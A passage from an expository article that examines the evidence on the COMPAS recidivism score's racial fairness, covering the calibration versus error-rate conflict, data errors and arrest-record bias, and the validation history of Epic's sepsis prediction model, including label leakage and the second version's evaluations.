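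Flores and colleagues used a related test, calibration, which requires that Black and white defendants with the same score be equally likely to reoffend. They reanalysed 5,278 of ProPublica's cases. Among defendants rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. Once their regression included the score, adding race did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount. The score's AUROC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. They concluded that COMPAS showed no racial bias by the standards psychologists use for educational tests.

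Some of their other objections were weaker. They complained that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, and reran the error rates counting only high scores as flags. Both false positive rates fell, to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them rose from about two to nearly three. They also argued that ProPublica should not have tested the recidivism scale on defendants awaiting trial, because Northpointe had designed it for people on probation or parole. But Broward County used it on those defendants, so the objection applies to the county as much as to the reporters.

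COMPAS's defenders judged it by whether people with the same rating reoffended at similar rates across groups. By that standard, the score treated men and women differently, though this disparity attracted less attention. According to ProPublica, 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. A high score therefore overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

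### Why both sets of figures could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two criteria conflict whenever the groups have different base rates. The proof needs only the definitions. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p, so that pN of them reoffend and (1 − p)N do not.

1. The score flags all the reoffenders except those it misses, so the number of correct flags is (1 − FNR) × pN, where FNR is the false negative rate.
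2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false flags is (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false flags divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N. N cancels out.

The result is:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts fit it exactly, as they must:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
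- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor, the odds of a new arrest, depends on the group and not on the score. If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the second and third factors are identical, so the false positive rates must differ in proportion to those odds. If Northpointe had adjusted COMPAS so that both groups had the whole sample's PPV (61.4%) and false negative rate (37.4%), the false positive rate would still have been 41.8% for Black defendants and 25.6% for white defendants.

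The county could instead equalise the error rates, for example by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones. If both groups had the error rates of the whole sample, the flag would be correct for 67% of flagged Black defendants and 56% of flagged white defendants. White defendants could then complain that the county was treating them as riskier than they were. The error rates and the accuracy of the flag can both be equal across the two groups only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. This constraint applies to any method of sorting people into two classes, including a judge working without software.

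Chouldechova notes that other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if a score is calibrated, the average score for reoffenders and the average score for non-reoffenders generally cannot both be equal across groups.

The unequal error rates ProPublica found cannot alone show that the formula treats Black defendants worse than white defendants who are equally likely to reoffend. The identity implies that a score without this flaw would produce unequal error rates too. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

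But the identity does not show that COMPAS was fair. Calibration is a weak guarantee, since a score that gave every defendant the average risk for their neighbourhood could be calibrated while ignoring everything the individual had done. Unequal false positive rates also do harm, even when arithmetic explains them. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high score. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average sentences of Black and white defendants then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. With ProPublica's figures and an extra year for anyone scored above "low", Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

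Whether that is acceptable for the sake of scores that mean the same thing for everybody is a moral question. The answer may depend on what officials do with a score. Chouldechova points out that some agencies use high scores to decide who gets help, in which case a false positive may benefit the person scored.

### Mistakes in the data and doubts about the formula

Both sides had relied on ProPublica's data files, which contained an error that went unreported for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the defendants by assessment date. The arrest records ended in April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped the people assessed after that date who had no new arrest, but had kept those who had one. This left 998 too many recidivists in the two-year file. Without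 them, the share of defendants with a new arrest within two years falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The error hardly affects ProPublica's main finding. Barenstein removed only people with a new arrest, so the false positive rates stayed the same, and the false negative rates changed little. But the PPV fell along with the base rate. If the error rates for the whole sample stay as ProPublica measured them, a base rate of 36.2% implies that about 52% of flags were correct, not 61%. The error had therefore made COMPAS look better than it was. It also inflated the rearrest rates that Flores and colleagues reported for each level of risk.

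Rudin and colleagues rejected the claim, based on ProPublica's regression, that Black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. They tried to reconstruct COMPAS's secret formula from the published scores. Northpointe's documentation describes a straight-line relationship between score and age, but the lowest scores at each age followed a curve. ProPublica had assumed a relationship with age that differed from this curve. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the true relationship, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company could check, and they lacked the answers to many of the survey questions, including all those about work, education and drugs.

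Rudin and colleagues also found many defendants with long criminal records and low scores. Outsiders cannot tell whether these scores came from mistakes in data entry or calculation, or whether the formula gave criminal history surprisingly little weight. They conclude that the argument over fairness had distracted people from the formula's secrecy, and that courts should use simple published models. In several datasets, models that used only age and a count of past crimes predicted as well as complicated ones. Rudin has a stake in the argument because she has developed such models, but other researchers' work also supports the finding about accuracy.

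### Software against untrained people

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid supplied some of that other evidence in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), which compared COMPAS with people recruited online. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses their data, describes the study's design. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's files and wrote a short description of each. Four hundred people each read 50 descriptions that omitted race and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. Another group read descriptions that included race.

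COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. People recruited online with no expertise in criminal justice did about as well, and so did a statistical model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. This was a new and damaging criticism because it gave counties little reason to buy COMPAS even if the score was perfectly fair.

Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). When they repeated the experiment under similar conditions, they got nearly the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, so participants could learn how common reoffending was in the sample. Judges get no such feedback. When Lin and colleagues withheld it, people did clearly worse than the algorithms. The algorithms also did better than people on the three other datasets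 the team tried, and when both were given more information.

The reply restores the general case for statistical prediction but does little to defend COMPAS in particular. An algorithm can outperform people and still be very simple, and nothing in the reply shows that 137 inputs work better than two. Neither experiment used judges, who see the defendant and hear from lawyers.

### Rearrest as a record of reoffending

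Every figure so far uses arrest as the measure of reoffending. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, lists reasons to doubt that measure. Many crimes go undetected, police patrol some places more heavily than others, and some groups are more likely to be arrested at the same level of offending. The records also cover only people who were free to reoffend, whereas courts use the scores on everyone, including those they will detain.

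Suppose, for example, that 60% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, but that police arrest 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, almost exactly the rates in Broward County, even though both groups reoffended equally often. If Black and white defendants with the same score were then rearrested at equal rates, the white defendants would have reoffended more often, so a score calibrated to arrests would be biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's error rates would be wrong too, since some of its "false positives" would be people who had reoffended without getting caught. Nobody knows the real arrest rates, so the example shows only that arrest records cannot establish whether COMPAS was biased.

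Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, build on this objection. Economists and computer scientists had argued that forcing a score to satisfy a fairness criterion makes it less accurate, so that courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that accuracy at predicting biased arrest records is the wrong thing to protect, and that a model constrained to be fair may predict violent crime better. They also argue that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias already in the data and that race causes higher scores, a claim that conflicts with the findings of Rudin and colleagues. Their evidence for amplification is weaker as a finding about COMPAS, because they describe ProPublica's files as its training data when the files record people COMPAS had already scored.

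*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) followed 8,690 of the Broward defendants from release until a new arrest. At first, Black and white defendants at the same risk level had similar rearrest records. After about nine months, a gap became detectable among those rated low risk. Black defendants in this group were rearrested sooner and more often, by up to 6.5 percentage points, and the gap remained even between people with identical scores. The researchers detected no gap among those rated medium or high risk.

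As a test of calibration, this result means that low scores slightly understated the chance that a Black defendant would be arrested again, the opposite of the bias ProPublica alleged. Han and colleagues suggest that the cause may be heavier policing or unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release. If the cause is policing, the scores may have predicted behaviour accurately and understated only the chance of arrest.

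Coston asked whether COMPAS predicts rearrest any better than it predicts traits it should not be predicting, such as being young or Black. The AUROC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. Her formal test did not establish that the score predicted rearrest better than it predicted age or race, though the result for race narrowly missed the threshold. Coston treats such a result as inconclusive, and the one for age calls for particular caution because the test compares the average size of prediction errors, which tends to be smaller for less common outcomes however poor the score is. If 20% of people have a trait, a forecaster who gives everyone a 20% chance of having it has a mean squared error of 0.16. If half of them have it, a forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance has an error of 0.25. This favored age in the comparison, since fewer than a third of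 the defendants were under 25, but not race, since about half were Black.

The violence score has a more basic weakness, which *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) traces to the rarity of violent crime. In ProPublica's data, people who were later arrested for a violent offence were 4.3 times as likely to have been flagged high-risk for violence as people who were not. Of the people in that file, 17.3% had such an arrest, and 47% of flags were correct. But Barenstein found that the violence file has the same surplus of recidivists, so 47% is probably too high. In most places, 2% to 5% of defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. At 3%, the same flag would be right 12% of the time, and a court that detained everyone flagged would lock up eight or nine people to prevent one violent offence. The flag's false positive rate was 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white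 defendants.

Pollanen also explains why heavy policing could make a score less accurate for the people who live under it. Many scores count markers such as previous arrests. Where police make more arrests, people who will never be violent collect more of these markers and become harder to tell apart from those who will. In Pollanen's example, two groups have the same rate of violence and the score flags the same share of violent people in each, but each marker appears in 35% of harmless people in the more policed group and 15% in the other. As a result, a flag is correct 11% of the time in the more policed group and 64% in the other. The model is simplified and the size of the gap depends on its assumptions, but no recalibration of the score would remove the gap.

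### What judges did with the scores

ProPublica and its first critics argued about the scores themselves. Neither tested whether the scores changed judges' decisions, or whether those decisions were fairer or safer than the ones judges would have made alone. Flores and colleagues had suggested that scores might reduce the bias already in the courts, which is the right comparison, but they offered no data on it.

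Most of the good field evidence concerns other tools. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Kentucky later adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score with a published formula. Pollanen notes that Stevenson found the PSA barely changed detention rates.

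*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), by Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen set of cases. Seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

Scores had more influence on sentencing in Virginia, which uses its own instrument. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom they regarded as less to blame. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending,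 so the judges were disregarding much of the information in the score. They had a reason to do so, because a sentence is meant to reflect guilt as well as risk.

For COMPAS itself, the most direct evidence is a working paper by Bo Cowgill, *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), which used the Broward data. Cowgill compared defendants just above and just below the boundary between two risk categories, who were nearly identical apart from the label. Those with the higher label spent longer in jail before trial, so a false positive in the county ProPublica studied could keep someone in jail longer. But a comparison at the boundary cannot show whether Broward's judges would have been more or less fair without any score.

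### COMPAS in law and in use

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS seven weeks after ProPublica's story. A judge who mentioned Eric Loomis's high scores had sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued in *State v. Loomis* that using the scores violated his right to due process, because he could not examine the secret formula, because the score described groups rather than him, and because it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that a judge may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required written warnings with every score, including that the method is a trade secret and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

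*Loomis* did not decide whether unequal error rates are unlawful discrimination, and a defendant who relied on ProPublica's figures alone would probably lose. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court held that a law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another.

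The public verdict of 2016 has held up better than the argument for it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) observes that the academic debate about calibration made little difference to public opinion, because the disparities "seemed to speak for themselves". Narayanan thinks that error rates are a useful warning sign, but that the focus on race drew attention away from the question of whether the state should jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, even if the predictions were equally accurate for everyone. Among researchers, COMPAS has been only partly rehabilitated. Few would now treat the unequal error rates as sufficient proof of a biased formula, but later work has given them other reasons to distrust the score, including its modest accuracy, its secrecy and its dependence on arrest records.

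Despite the dispute, Han and colleagues write that courts and supervision agencies still act directly on COMPAS scores. The formula remains secret, though a court can order limited access. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a federal lawsuit over parole in New York, Rudin was allowed to examine COMPAS as an expert witness in 2021, but Nguyen and colleagues report that the owners imposed strict confidentiality.

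## The Epic Sepsis Model: a hospital alarm that failed its test and was rebuilt

Epic Systems and the doctors who tested its sepsis alarm got different results partly because they disagreed about which patients had sepsis and when it began. The critics and defenders of COMPAS at least scored it against the same arrest records.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that damages the patient's own organs. One in three people who die in an American hospital has it, according to CDC figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't be certain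 until afterwards, so hospitals wanted software that would detect sepsis sooner. Tarabichi, a critical-care doctor at the MetroHealth System in Cleveland, warned in a 2021 talk, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, that rushing emergency doctors leads to misdiagnoses and needless antibiotics.

### How the first version worked

Epic sells the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released a model that used those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was a penalised logistic regression. Like Google's flu model, it was linear on the log-odds scale, but it had many inputs, each with its own weight. The inputs included demographic details, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The penalty shrank the weights towards zero to reduce overfitting.

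The software recalculated the score, which runs from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. It alerted staff when a patient's score reached a threshold the hospital chose. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and a PPV of 16%. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, though there was little independent evidence about its performance. Tarabichi asked "where was the data?", noting that more than 100 institutions used it.

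### The Michigan test

In June 2021, a team at the University of Michigan's hospital system published the most influential test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below the range Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, the published totals work out as follows.

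| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) while flagging 18% of all hospitalisations. Its specificity was 83%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value), compared with 7% if patients had been flagged at random. Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. If they had reassessed patients every time the score was high, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

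Wong and colleagues also compared the model with the hospital's existing care. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the model identified only 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed. But the 7% is 183 divided by all 2,552 patients with sepsis, including those whom doctors treated promptly, so it understates the share of slowly treated cases that the model caught.

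Epic disputed the study. It told Jercich that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one. It said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that in practice the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic also said the system had helped save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated it with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality.

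The argument about the threshold is weak. Six was within Epic's suggested range, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases. A different threshold would not have changed the AUROC. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better. Sepsis is so dangerous that a hospital might reasonably accept 37 other alerts to find one patient whose treatment was late. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how staff respond to alerts, which a study of old records could not test.

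### Billing codes and antibiotic orders

Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, blamed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures on how Epic had labelled its data. He said Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Tarabichi describes the label a little differently, as a diagnosis together with a sepsis-specific order or a completed form in the patient's chart, and says the model was trained to warn six hours earlier. In both accounts, the label depended on what clinicians had noticed and recorded.

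Billing codes are a poor reference standard for an alarm because billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as a non-case. The Michigan team applied criteria close to those of the CDC and Medicare, based on test results and signs of organ damage as well as diagnostic codes. Singh said that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Later work supports that reading. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that defined sepsis by diagnostic codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

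Epic had also included antibiotic orders among the model's inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the score can rise because of the doctor's suspicion. When that happens, the model looks accurate but gives the doctor no new information, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions. For the last row of the table, they kept only predictions made before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis.

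| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of testing or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Many of the predictions behind the excellent result in the first row came after sepsis had begun. In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the base rate, so an alert carried no information. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. A University of Michigan article summarized the finding for the public in its title, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

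Leakage explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that had no access to clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, because hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, by 0.15. The scoring method, which used the highest score in each stay, may have lowered both figures. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, while the others typically stayed for 86 hours, which left more time for a stray high score. This could help explain why Epic's model did slightly worse than guessing.

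### Nine hospitals and one randomised trial

Both Michigan studies came from the same academic hospital, which treats unusually complicated cases. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test of the first version on more than 800,000 encounters at nine other hospitals, from 2020 to 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below the 0.76 at the bottom of Epic's range. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The model also did worse at hospitals whose patients had more cancer and other illnesses, perhaps because abnormal test results are common in these patients even without sepsis. The results varied enough that a hospital could not assume its own would match Michigan's.

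The strongest evidence in the model's favour came from a randomised trial of the first version at MetroHealth. Tarabichi's team first ran the model silently in the emergency department for nine months, using a threshold of 5. They judged it by whether patients with a suspected infection died or spent at least three days in intensive care. Its sensitivity was 89.5%, its specificity 68.4% and its PPV 27%. In 53.6% of cases the alert came before the patient received antibiotics, so it could have led to earlier treatment for some patients.

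From August to December 2019, the software assigned patients to two groups by the last digit of an internal identification number. When a patient in one group triggered an alert, a flag appeared on the department's electronic board and a pharmacist was notified. For the other group, the system recorded alerts but showed them to no one. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, compared the 598 patients who triggered alerts. The mortality figures below are from Tarabichi's talk.

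| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of the next 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Died in hospital | 4.6% | 8.0% | 0.086 |
| Died within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% | 0.077 |

Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and spent more of the following month alive and at home. Doctors did not prescribe antibiotics to a larger share of them, which had been one of the fears. The trial did not establish that the alerts improved survival, because only 48 patients died within 28 days and the difference in deaths between the groups could have arisen by chance. A Case Western Reserve University news release was nonetheless titled *Early warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates*. The trial also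 took place in only one department, and it tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### How a poor predictor can still help

The Michigan researchers studied how well the model predicts sepsis. Tarabichi told Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021), that the trial tested a different question: "Can a physician do better with the presence of a model?" The two questions can have different answers.

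The model was a better predictor in Cleveland than in Michigan, partly because the team used it only in the emergency department and judged it against a different outcome. It also compared well with simple scores that hospitals might use instead. One common rule, which counts signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, had a sensitivity of 91% for the same outcomes but a specificity of only 13%. Those figures came from a separate study of different patients, so the comparison is rough.

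False alarms also caused little disruption. During the silent run the alert went off fewer than 12 times a day on average, and in the trial it was a flag on a board that staff already watched. A pharmacist who checks a patient's chart and finds nothing loses a few minutes. The same PPV would be much harder to tolerate if every alert interrupted a doctor or led straight to treatment.

An alert can be useful even when the doctor already suspects sepsis. In the trial, the median time between ordering an antibiotic and giving it fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. The doctor had already decided to treat the patient by then, so this part of the gain cannot have come from the model detecting something the doctor had missed. Pharmacists probably learned sooner that a patient was urgent and prepared the drug faster. Label leakage makes a model useless for finding cases doctors have missed, but it does less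 harm when the model helps a team act on cases it already suspects.

Some of the credit for the trial's result belongs to the hospital. Before the trial, MetroHealth had trained its staff, standardised its response to sepsis and given pharmacists a part in it. Tarabichi told Relias Media, in *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, that the care team, not the tool, had saved the lives. The trial had no group in which a simple rule alerted the same pharmacists, so it cannot show that MetroHealth needed Epic's model in particular. The benefit also did not appear everywhere. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

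### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. Company documents that STAT obtained and described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic addressed most of the critics' complaints. The new model used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it.

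The second version also switched to gradient-boosted trees, a technique that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It has 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

Its training label is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection enough to order a culture and antibiotics, and a standard score of organ damage worsens by at least two points at around the same time. This is more precise than a billing code, but it still misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

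Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The team included Wong and Singh, from the 2021 Michigan study, and Tarabichi, who had published opposing evidence on the first version, and it judged the new version by an agreed standard. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

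| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

For Michigan, Bayes' theorem gives:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 0.13

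Among 1,000 patients, the model would flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and 163 of the 959 without it. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

The first version ran silently alongside the second, so the two could be compared directly. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and the second version beat it at every site and every threshold. This comparison measures the improvement better than setting the second version's 0.92 against the 0.63 from 2021, because the first version also scored much higher at some of these sites than it had in the original Michigan study. That was partly because the new study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited the emergency department and went home. But the comparison does not show how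 much of the improvement came from the new method and how much from local training, since all four health systems had trained the second version on their own patients.

The new model also did better on the test where the old one had done badly. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, it warned a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the site.

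Two features of the study favor the model. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The hospitals were also using the alerts, which could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new model replaced the old one.

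### Different definitions, different scores

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, ran the second version silently in 2024, so its alerts could not influence anyone's decisions. Dutta and colleagues scored it on 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. The positive predictive values (PPVs) are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

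| Definition | Main use | Base rate | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row of the table covers the same software and the same patients. A hospital that wants to improve its Medicare ratings could cite the highest AUROC in the table, but about 14 of every 15 patients the software flagged did not have sepsis by Medicare's definition.

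The mix of patients mattered even more than the definition. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home. Few of them had sepsis, and they were easy to rank below gravely ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 rather than 0.89.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test Kamran and colleagues had devised. Under Sepsis-3, removing predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC, but removing those made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. They still concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse on predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with their lactate result.

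That fall may have occurred because the restriction left a sicker and more uniform group of patients, who are harder to rank. In the same analysis, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the PPV across different levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, as it tends to do when the base rate is higher. In the four-system study, the AUROC before the first lactate order was still between 0.81 and 0.90. The model probably still depends somewhat on doctors' suspicions, but much less than the first version did.

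### One score per patient or one per prediction

Most of these AUROCs use a single score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began. Nurses and doctors instead see a stream of predictions, any of which may set off an alert. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two approaches in 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, using the model's second version without local training.

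When evaluated by patient, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. For patients who developed sepsis, this method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays were short (the median was 4.7 hours), which left little time for a false alarm.

Tuttle and colleagues then checked each hour of each stay, starting two hours after admission, to see whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues had also scored individual predictions, and their AUROCs were higher, at 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon, but staff would still have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Local training and Tuttle and colleagues' exclusion of the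 early hours, when sepsis is most common, may each account for some of the difference.

The two teams' results also conflict on how to make the alerts manageable. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and estimated that doing so for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the total. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A premature alert for a patient who later develops sepsis can silence a later, timely one. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore check which alerts the rule suppresses.

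Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues tested whether the second version helps patients, and both groups call for research on this. The MetroHealth trial used the first version, so its results cannot show whether the second helps.

### The Northwell meta-analysis and the hospitals still using the first version

A month after the four-system study appeared, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health in New York published a much less favourable result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled outside tests of several Epic models. The combined AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

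Epic objected that the studies mostly tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and had passed an independent test at four health systems. The objection is correct for the sepsis model. All three pooled sepsis studies (the 2021 Michigan study, the study by Kamran and colleagues, and the one at nine hospitals) tested the first version. The first two also cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, so the analysis counted some patients twice. Patel and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2025, and they acknowledge that Epic had since updated several of its models.

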